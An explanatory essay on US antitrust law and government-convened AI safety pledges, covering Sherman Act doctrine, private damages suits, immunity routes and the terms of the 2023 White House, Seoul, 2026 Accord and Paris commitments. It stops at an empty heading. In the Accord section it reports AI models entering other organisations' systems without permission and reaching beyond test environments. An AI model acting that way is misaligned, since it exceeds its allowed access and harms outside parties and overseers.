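# Antitrust Law and AI Industry Commitments Convened by Governments

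## What antitrust law forbids, who can sue, and what counts as immunity

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits what rival firms may agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust statute in the United States, makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal. Since 2023, governments have brought competing AI developers together to make the same safety promises. For example, the White House did this in July 2023 and again in September 2026, and the hosts of a summit in Seoul did it in May 2024. Such a promise is a convened pledge, meaning a voluntary promise that rival firms make at a government's invitation and that no statute or order requires. A convened pledge may be the kind of agreement that Section 1 covers, because rivals make the same promise together.

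The most recent of these pledges is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page document on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. They signed it around a single table with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Suppose that a customer who pays monthly for a chatbot comes to believe that the developers used the Accord as cover for an understanding to hold back better models, and sues them under Section 1. Her suit is imaginary, but subscribers had filed a real one eleven days before the signing, over earlier public statements about slowing development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the imaginary suit, the companies'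 lawyers reply that the president invited them. The strength of that defence depends on what the customer has to prove and on what kind of legal protection an invitation could provide.

### The elements of a Section 1 claim

Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A plaintiff must prove an agreement, an unreasonable restraint of trade, and an effect on interstate or foreign commerce.

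An agreement is a commitment by two or more independent firms to a common scheme, which may be written, spoken or inferred from conduct. A developer that delays a model because of alarming results in its own tests has made no agreement with another firm, so Section 1 does not apply. An agreement between firms need not be enforceable in court, and cartels seldom write enforceable contracts. A pledge that is only "morally binding" can therefore still be an agreement. The signatures on the Accord prove agreement only to its written terms. The customer in the example alleges a further understanding to hold models back, which she would have to prove separately.

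The statute does not contain the word "unreasonable," and read literally, Section 1 would outlaw many ordinary contracts, since any contract restrains the people who make it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) that it has long read "restraint of trade" to mean undue restraint, a reading that goes back to the Standard Oil case of 1911. Most antitrust law on agreements concerns which restraints are undue.

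The customer could easily prove the commerce element, because companies that sell subscriptions over the internet to people in every state are plainly engaged in interstate commerce.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, courts condemn a small group of agreements without examining their purpose or effects. The rule applies to restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", a phrase the Supreme Court repeated in the American Express case. Price fixing is the standard example, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds agreements to divide markets and to restrict output. Typically only horizontal restraints, those between competitors, qualify. Nearly all vertical agreements, those between firms at different levels of a supply chain, fall outside the rule. The Accord involves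 both kinds of relationship, since Nvidia mostly supplies the other five signatories, which compete with one another.

If the customer proves that the developers agreed to restrict output and the court applies the per se rule, the developers cannot argue in their defense that their motives were good or that the restriction did no harm.

How a court treats a restraint therefore depends largely on whether it is naked or ancillary. A naked restraint limits competition without serving any wider productive cooperation between the parties. An ancillary restraint is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project. The usual illustration is Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises, which a federal appeals court decided in 1985. Two retailers, one selling appliances and the other building materials, built adjoining stores and promised not to stock each other's lines. On its own, that promise would have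 been a division of the market. But neither retailer would have wanted to build beside a neighbour that could benefit from its advertising and sales staff without paying for them, so the promise helped get the new stores built, and the court treated it as ancillary. Judge Easterbrook wrote, in a passage that Felstead quotes, that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

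Agreements between AI developers could fall on either side of this line. Two developers that test each other's unreleased models might agree to keep what they learn from their product teams. That restricts how each may use valuable information, but the testing could hardly go ahead without it. If developers only promised not to release a stronger model before the spring, a plaintiff would call that a naked restraint because it isn't part of any joint project.

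Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when the product could not exist without some restraint among rivals. Sports leagues are the classic example, because teams have to agree on rules before they can sell a game. Courts also use an intermediate method, the "quick look", for arrangements whose harm to competition would be obvious to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics.

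Everything else falls under the rule of reason, the test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The parties in the American Express case accepted a framework in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff proves that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If she succeeds, the defendants show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
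3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could reasonably achieve the same benefit by means less harmful to competition.

The plaintiff can meet her first burden directly, by proving reduced output, increased prices or decreased quality, or indirectly, by proving that the defendants have market power and adding some evidence that the restraint harms competition. In the American Express case, which concerned contract terms that stopped merchants from steering customers towards other cards, the government plaintiffs failed at this first step. They had evidence of higher merchant fees, but the Court said that they had looked at only one side of the market and that card transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013. It would not infer harm from price and output figures without some evidence that output was restricted or that prices were above a competitive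 level.

That reasoning would help AI developers. Their models have been getting better and cheaper, so the customer would have to show that, without the rivals' agreement, the models would have improved even faster or prices would have fallen even further. But the Court also observed in American Express that plaintiffs challenging a horizontal restraint may not need to define the market precisely. That could help her, because defining a market often takes years and requires several economists.

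Courts applied this framework in the litigation over limits on what American universities could give student athletes. The trial court found that the limits had "significant anticompetitive effects", since recruits would otherwise have received more. The universities' association then had to justify the limits (Hovenkamp, 2021), and the plaintiffs could still win by showing a less restrictive way to serve the same purpose. They showed this for limits on education-related benefits, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 2021.

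At the second step, only benefits to competition count, which may be the most awkward part of the test for safety pledges. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted an unnamed antitrust expert who applied the case to AI and concluded that it arguably stops courts from weighing non-competition benefits such as safety against harm to competition. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement gives buyers a more reliable product, or information about it that no single firm could credibly supply, because courts can weigh benefits in the market.

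### Who can bring a case

The Justice Department enforces Section 1 in civil and criminal proceedings, and only it can bring criminal charges. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a corporation and, for an individual, a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for naked agreements such as price fixing and bid rigging. A prosecution over a document that executives signed in front of the president seems unlikely, at least while that president is in office, but the government generally has five years to bring charges, which is longer than a presidential term.

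The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings only civil cases. It enforces a statute that forbids unfair methods of competition, which courts read to include any violation of the Sherman Act. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents and can enforce their states' antitrust laws. None of these officials needs the White House's permission to sue, and the state officials do not answer to it.

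Most antitrust suits, however, come from businesses and individuals seeking damages, according to the FTC. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets any person sue if an antitrust violation injures their "business or property". Courts have added two limits on these claims that matter to the customer in the example.

A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury. Under Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat (1977), the plaintiff's loss must be of the type that antitrust law exists to prevent, and it must flow from whatever makes the defendant's conduct unlawful. A subscriber who pays the same price for a worse service because rivals stopped competing has suffered that type of loss. But if her provider would have delayed the model on its own anyway, the agreement did not cause her loss, and she has no antitrust injury. A competitor that stayed out of the agreement and sold more as a result could not sue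 over the slowdown either.

The other filter bars most indirect purchasers from recovering damages under federal law. In Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois (1977), the Supreme Court held that the claim belongs to the buyer who dealt directly with the wrongdoer. That buyer recovers the whole overcharge, even if it passed some of the cost on to its own customers, so courts don't have to trace the money down the chain. Someone who pays OpenAI for ChatGPT is a direct purchaser. If a small software company sells a tool that runs on OpenAI's models, its customers are indirect purchasers, and the federal damages claim belongs to the company. Many states, including California, let indirect purchasers sue under state law, so much of the litigation moves to state-law claims. People who use a free chatbot paid nothing, so they would struggle to show an injury to their business or property.

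A private plaintiff can also ask for an injunction if an agreement threatens to harm her. If the signatories regard a pledge as important to public safety, a court order to abandon part of it might matter more to them than damages.

### What a losing defendant pays

A successful private plaintiff receives three times her actual damages, plus the costs of the suit and reasonable lawyers' fees. Defendants who win do not recover their lawyers' fees.

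Liability is also joint and several, so each participant in the agreement owes the full amount, including damages for harm to its rivals' customers, and the plaintiffs may collect it from whichever participant they choose. In *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981), a buyer of ready-mix concrete had sued one supplier for conspiring with others to raise prices. During the exchange of evidence, the supplier learned which three firms its alleged partners were and tried to bring them into the case to contribute to any award. Counsel acknowledged at oral argument that the buyer was free to single out one firm. The U.S. Supreme Court found no right to contribution in the antitrust statutes and declined to create one, leaving the matter to Congress. In 2005, trial lawyer Harry Reasoner still described "significant scholarly and Congressional debate" over such rules in the *Prepared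 Statement of Harry M. Reasoner* to a commission reviewing the antitrust laws.

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how these rules combine. Four developers agree to hold back new models for a year. Together they have 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. The plaintiffs' economist persuades the jury that the same service would have cost $17 a month under full competition, so each subscriber was overcharged $3 a month. The three largest developers settle before trial for a total of $180 million. The smallest, which has 500,000 of the subscribers, goes to trial and loses.

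| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge per subscriber | $3 × 12 months | $36 |
| Overcharge for all subscribers | $36 × 10 million | $360 million |
| Trebled damages | $360 million × 3 | $1.08 billion |
| Owed by the smallest developer | $1.08 billion − $180 million | $900 million |

The smallest developer overcharged its own subscribers by $18 million. It owes fifty times that, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees, because courts treble the damages before subtracting the settlements and because it cannot make the other three developers contribute. This risk pushes defendants to settle early, even when they think they have a good case. The plaintiffs would have the most difficulty proving the $3 figure, because when the complaint is that a service improved too slowly, an economist has to put a price on models that nobody released.

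### Four things that people call protection

When a developer's executives ask whether a government's invitation "protects" them, they may have any of four different things in mind.

Some conduct falls outside the statute because an element of the claim is missing, so firms do not need immunity for it. A firm that adopts a safety policy on its own has made no agreement, and rivals that agree only to publish reports on their own testing may not have restrained trade.

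When a court finds that an immunity applies, it dismisses the claim, whoever brought it, even if the conduct restrained trade and the other elements of a violation are present. Judges therefore construe immunities narrowly.

A defence on the merits contests a claim but does not bar it. For instance, firms may try to prove that a restraint was ancillary or that its benefits to competition outweighed the harm. Such a defence can succeed completely, but it may take years, and the firms have to hand over their internal messages during the case.

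An enforcer can also decide not to sue. The Justice Department can tell firms that it has no present intention to challenge what they propose, and the FTC can give similar advice. This removes one likely opponent for now, but the agency can change its position, and its decision does not bind a state attorney general or the subscriber in the example.

Before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune. The Sherman Act gives the government no general power to issue such a waiver. Officials can decline to bring their own cases, but they cannot extinguish a private plaintiff's claim without authority from Congress.

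### The recognised routes to immunity

Lawyers for the signatories would have four main routes to consider.

- **Petitioning.** Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, antitrust law does not reach genuine efforts to influence government, even when rivals make them together and hope to gain from the result.
- **State action.** Private firms escape liability when they carry out a clearly expressed policy of one of the fifty states and that state actively supervises them, so a federal invitation cannot supply this immunity.
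- **Implied repeal.** A court may hold that a later federal regulatory scheme is so clearly incompatible with antitrust law that Congress must have meant to displace it, as the Supreme Court did for parts of the securities business in 2007.
- **Express statute.** Congress can write an exemption itself, as in the Defense Production Act, which gives firms a defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved under the act's formal procedures.

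A pledge convened by the government does not by itself fall under any statutory exemption. The Defense Production Act comes closest because it also involves firms cooperating voluntarily at the government's request. But its antitrust defence first requires official findings and the attorney general's involvement, which a signing ceremony does not provide.

Two other statutes partly protect particular activities. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to their actual damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as he described it in March 2026, exempts firms that exchange information about cyber threats. He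 thinks its wording might cover some AI safety research, but he is unsure enough to recommend a new law.

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go further than existing statutes do. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special exemption, and several preferred guidance from the agencies. Guidance could clarify for firms what the agencies are likely to challenge, but it would not change the subscriber's right to sue.

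## What the AI companies promised, and how governments brought them together

How much antitrust protection the AI companies need depends on what they promised. A company's promise to audit its own models carries little antitrust risk, but a joint promise to hold models back could carry a great deal. The most important government-convened pledges are the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, the Accord, and the Paris Call, which nine companies signed about six weeks after the Accord. Companies also made narrower promises in New Delhi in February 2026, and the White House finished another voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it.

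### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI. The White House then held another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, at the companies' request, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

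On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted the same eight commitments. The text has no named author. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), encourage outsiders to report flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to label AI-generated sound and images, research the risks of AI to society, and build systems that help with problems such as disease and climate change.

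The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than all those already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The testing promise therefore did not apply to any product on sale on the day of the announcement.

The information-sharing commitment also required each company to set up or join a forum where companies could develop and adopt shared safety standards. Five days after the commitments were announced, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. The government's list had led four rivals to set up a permanent organisation, although they had probably been planning it beforehand.

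Eight more companies accepted the commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported. Apple could therefore read what the other fifteen had promised before it decided.

The text offered the companies nothing in return, but it said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Officials said at the time that an executive order was coming. President Biden signed it in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Within about three months, part of a voluntary promise had become a legal duty for those developers. President Trump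 revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

No official had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. The FTC can sue a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise, but it would do so under its consumer protection powers. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The companies averaged just over half the available points overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where publishing the details would help a thief.

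The text does not mention antitrust. It describes the commitments as "consistent with existing laws and regulations", which gives the companies no exemption and would weaken any argument that the White House meant to suspend the Sherman Act.

### Seoul and the promise not to build

The British and Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit they hosted in May 2024. Sixteen organisations accepted the same text. They included the largest American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung Electronics of Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later.

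Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and explain how the organisation would keep its models below them. An organisation that could not do so committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This clause is the part of the four pledges that most resembles a limit on output, because a company that keeps the promise may have to withhold a product that customers want.

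But each organisation sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose that one developer sets its threshold at helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and another sets its threshold at helping an expert design a new one. If both build models that can help the novice but not the expert, and neither finds an adequate safeguard, the first developer has to withhold its model, while the second can release its model without breaking the same promise. The text also lets an organisation change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

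The two governments relied on publication rather than penalties or inspections, so that anyone could compare a company's framework with its conduct. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories. The commitments let companies leave sensitive commercial information out of their public reports and give a fuller version to trusted actors such as governments. This may also reduce antitrust risk, since the system can work without rivals seeing each other's confidential plans. The text does not mention antitrust or state that it has legal force.

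Companies made their next commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Indian and foreign developers promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, so that governments could plan for changes in employment. They also promised to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. They accepted no limit on development or release. In a separate declaration at the summit, governments stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reported.

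### The White House in 2026

In June 2026, the American government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. An executive order that month required officials to prepare a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models. Officials reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it.

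Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House that week to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models, the most advanced ones. Keeping the framework secret creates a legal difficulty, because a subscriber who suspects that the companies agreed to delay their models cannot check whether it called for the delay, and the companies cannot cite a public text to show that it didn't.

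The Accord followed on 29 September, and this time President Trump published the document himself, on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with the heads of five of the six companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the sixth. The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

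It is unclear who drafted the Accord. The text uses the companies' "we", although the president was also a signatory, and begins from the position that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models then commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
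2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

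Recent incidents prompted the wording about hacking. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices. This provision may be the most important in the Accord for antitrust purposes, because it commits rivals to regular meetings whose results nobody yet knows.

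The reported terms do not require any company to delay, slow or cancel a model. Before the meeting, some technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development, and Basu described Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of a slowdown. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but said that AI firms should police themselves. Mascellino noted that the Accord created no new regulatory requirements. The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations over time, and that they were committed to them regardless. That statement supports the government's case that the promises were voluntary, and would weaken a company's later claim in court that it had no choice.

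The administration did not openly threaten the companies at the signing. The vice president said it preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The president also backed the construction of more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), although none of the Accord's reported terms made that support depend on signing. Regulation remained possible, since the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Executives would also have remembered the export controls in June. It is hard to judge from outside how much pressure they felt.

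Under the reported terms, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The terms do not require the company to publish the results or send them to the government, and they set no deadline or penalty. They also do not mention antitrust, and officials have refused the companies' request for an exemption.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, including heads of government, AI company leaders and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

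Nine states and nine companies signed the same text. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States did not sign, and the American companies made these promises at the invitation of a foreign president.

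The developers committed to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, including models still in training or used only inside the company. The text gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not describe the circumstances in which a company must stop a model, so a company could install the mechanism and never use it.

The rest of the text emphasises joint work more than the Accord does. Governments, researchers and developers agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods and results. They recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including directly between AI companies, and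 of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

In the Paris Call, companies promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The promise is voluntary until an authority turns such a standard into law. After that, companies must follow the standard regardless of what they signed. The governments offered confidential channels for whistleblowers and acknowledged that developers need "legal certainty" about liability for large-scale damage. The text does not mention competition law.

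The signatories of the Paris Call created no body to check compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacked enforcement power. CeSIA was judging it as a safety measure, but to an antitrust lawyer, a lack of enforcement makes a pledge look less like a cartel, because cartel members usually want to be able to catch and punish cheats.

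### Who signed and who did not

The signatories changed considerably from one pledge to the next. The table shows the companies that signed at least two of the four, except Inflection, which signed the first two.

| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
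| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Joined later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IBM | Joined later | Yes | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven signatories in 2023 but did not sign the Accord. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the four. An agreement among the Accord's signatories would therefore leave customers with several other suppliers. This matters both for the agreement's effect on the market and for the firms outside it.

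Nvidia is an unusual signatory because its main business is selling chips to AI developers, some of which also train models on other chips. It also develops its own models, so the requirements on training and deployment could apply to it directly. Samsung, another chip manufacturer, had accepted the Seoul commitments as one of the original sixteen companies. A supplier's promise to audit its own models hardly affects its customers. Its attendance at regular meetings on safety standards could affect them more, especially if participants discussed which developers should receive chips. The Accord's reported terms do not cover the allocation of chips.

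### Five kinds of clause

Most of the promises fall into five kinds, which call for different amounts of contact between rivals.

| Kind of clause | White House 2023–24 | Seoul | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Own safety tests; security for model weights | Risk assessments; thresholds; clear responsibilities | Monitoring; checking team; board committee | Shutdown mechanisms; risk management; protection for internal researchers |
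| Outside testing and audit | External testers; rewards for reporting flaws | External testers; reports of flaws from outsiders | Independent auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Information sharing | Risks, shared with governments and companies; public reports | Public reports; fuller details for governments | No specific duty | Serious incidents; standardised findings; public repository |
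| Common standards | Forum for shared standards | Current best practices | Regular meetings on standards | Common evaluation framework |
| Conditions for not developing or releasing a model | None | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's own thresholds | None | Ability to pause or shut down, with no stated trigger |

The sorting leaves out some of the White House promises, such as labelling AI-generated content and researching AI's effects on society. These concern product features and research priorities more than the control of dangerous models.

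Most of the Accord consists of internal controls, which a company can carry out without consulting its competitors or telling them how it does so. The same is true of outside audits, as long as each company picks its own auditor. If the six signatories jointly appointed one auditor, or agreed to accept only auditors from a short list, the audit clause would start to work as a common standard, and auditors left off the list might object.

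The antitrust risk of sharing information depends on what the companies share and with whom. A warning that criminals have found a way around a common safeguard reveals little about a company's commercial plans. A report that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability may reveal to rivals how far along the model is and what it can do. The White House and Paris texts both cover sharing between companies, but neither distinguishes between these two kinds of information. The Seoul text directs the most sensitive details towards governments instead.

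Setting common standards requires competitors to work together. The Accord's reported terms do not specify what the signatories may discuss at their meetings, or require an official or an antitrust lawyer to attend. The Paris Call includes governments and researchers in developing the evaluation framework, so a few developers are less likely to decide its contents alone.

Only the Seoul commitments include a condition under which a company must not build or release a model, and each company sets its own threshold for that condition. Work on common standards could bring those thresholds together. All six signatories of the Accord had already accepted the Seoul commitments. If their regular meetings produced a shared definition of intolerable risk, and each company wrote it into its own framework, the Seoul commitments would require all six to hold back models at the same point, even if no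 document they had signed mentioned a pause.

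## When public promises made together become an agreement

A plaintiff challenging a shared threshold for withholding models would first have to show that the developers had agreed on it. Parallel conduct, in which rivals do the same thing, is lawful unless it results from an agreement. A developer may read its competitors' published safety frameworks, notice that they have become stricter, and tighten its own. If all six signatories of the Accord did that, they could arrive at the same threshold without violating Section 1.

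But firms can also form an agreement without writing it down or saying it aloud. In Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp. (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Judges have spent decades working out how to distinguish such a commitment from firms simply copying one another, starting with two cases about cinemas.

### How courts infer an agreement

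In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the manager of a dominant chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents in the evening or as half of a double bill. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely did what he asked, although the government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the request with one another.

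The Supreme Court upheld the finding that the distributors had agreed. Each knew that the others had the same letter. Each stood to lose business if it imposed the restrictions alone and to gain if everyone did, and the restrictions broke sharply with their earlier practice. The Court held it was enough that the distributors joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". A government-convened pledge looks uncomfortably similar, since a powerful outsider puts the same text to competing firms and lets each see who else has it.

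Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp. (1954) had the opposite outcome. The owner of a new suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the distributors for first-run films, and every distributor refused. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Films earned more downtown, so refusing made sense for each distributor whatever the others did. The Court said that it had never held that parallel behaviour conclusively proves an agreement.

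In Monsanto, a maker of herbicides dropped a discount dealer after other dealers complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove an agreement, because a manufacturer may have its own reasons for dropping a dealer. The evidence must tend "to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently. The Court added that a dealer does not agree to a suggested price merely by charging it. The manufacturer must have sought the dealer's agreement, and the dealer must have communicated it. The discount dealer still won, partly because Monsanto had pressed another price-cutter to charge the suggested price and was told it would.

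In Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp. (1986), the Supreme Court considered whether the alleged conspiracy made economic sense. American television makers claimed that their Japanese rivals had conspired for about twenty years to sell at a loss, hoping to charge monopoly prices later. The Court thought this so unlikely that it required more persuasive evidence than usual. Matsushita would probably give AI developers little help, because an agreement to slow down makes obvious commercial sense if every developer finds the race expensive but is afraid to slow down first.

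Both of those decisions concerned what a plaintiff needs after the parties have exchanged evidence. Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly (2007) addressed what a plaintiff must allege at the start of the case. Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They cited the companies' failure to enter those territories and one chief executive's remark that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to make an agreement plausible. It ordered the case dismissed because a former monopolist has its own reasons to stay in its territory. The Court also worried that the cost of exchanging evidence would push innocent defendants to settle.

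### Plus factors

Plus factors are facts that, added to parallel conduct, make an agreement plausible. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind trial judges in California, described them in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) as "largely inconsistent with unilateral conduct but largely consistent with explicitly coordinated action". In that case, Guitar Center, the largest American retailer of musical instruments, had pressed Fender, Gibson and other manufacturers to forbid shops from advertising below a minimum price. The manufacturers adopted such policies, and guitar buyers sued. The court examined several plus factors and upheld the dismissal of the buyers' claim by two votes to one.

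| Plus factor | The court's reasoning in 2015 | Application to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Common motive | Competitors always want higher profits, so motive alone shows little | All of them might prefer a slower and cheaper race |
| Acting against self-interest | Each manufacturer had reason to please its largest customer | Holding back a finished model costs sales unless rivals hold back too |
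| Timing | The policies appeared over several years | Seven developers accepted the White House text on one day |
| Meetings | Trade association meetings gave an opportunity to agree, not proof of it | The Accord provides for regular meetings |

Whether similar conduct by AI developers suggests an agreement would depend mostly on whether each company was acting in its own interest. A company that finds its model helping testers design a pathogen has good reasons to delay its release, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, and would probably do so even if every rival went ahead. A plaintiff has much stronger evidence of an agreement if a company has said that it could not delay unless its rivals did too, and then they all delay.

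### Talking to rivals in public

Competitors can communicate through public announcements as well as in private. In December 1992, the Justice Department sued eight American airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which ran their shared database of fares. According to the department, an airline would post a fare increase weeks before it took effect, wait to see whether its rivals posted the same one, and withdraw or change it before anybody had bought a ticket at that price. Codes attached to the fares let an airline link a discount on one route to a rival's discount on another. The airlines agreed to settlements that restricted these advance announcements, so no court decided whether the exchange of fares had amounted to an agreement.

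The department's theory depended on the announcements being of little use to passengers but very useful to competitors. Many statements about AI safety are different, because customers, investors and legislators want to know how a developer handles dangerous models. But making a statement publicly isn't a defence. In a 1990 case about petrol prices, the Ninth Circuit held that rivals' public price announcements could help to prove an agreement, just as private exchanges could.

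Section 1 does not prohibit attempts to agree, so an invitation that every rival ignores does not violate it. The FTC can challenge some of these invitations as unfair methods of competition. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to describe in detail how his company would stop competing for its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. The FTC treated the call as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC's statute. Companies have usually settled invitation-to-collude cases, so appeals courts have said little about the limits of the FTC's authority over them.

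### Four ways to make the same promise

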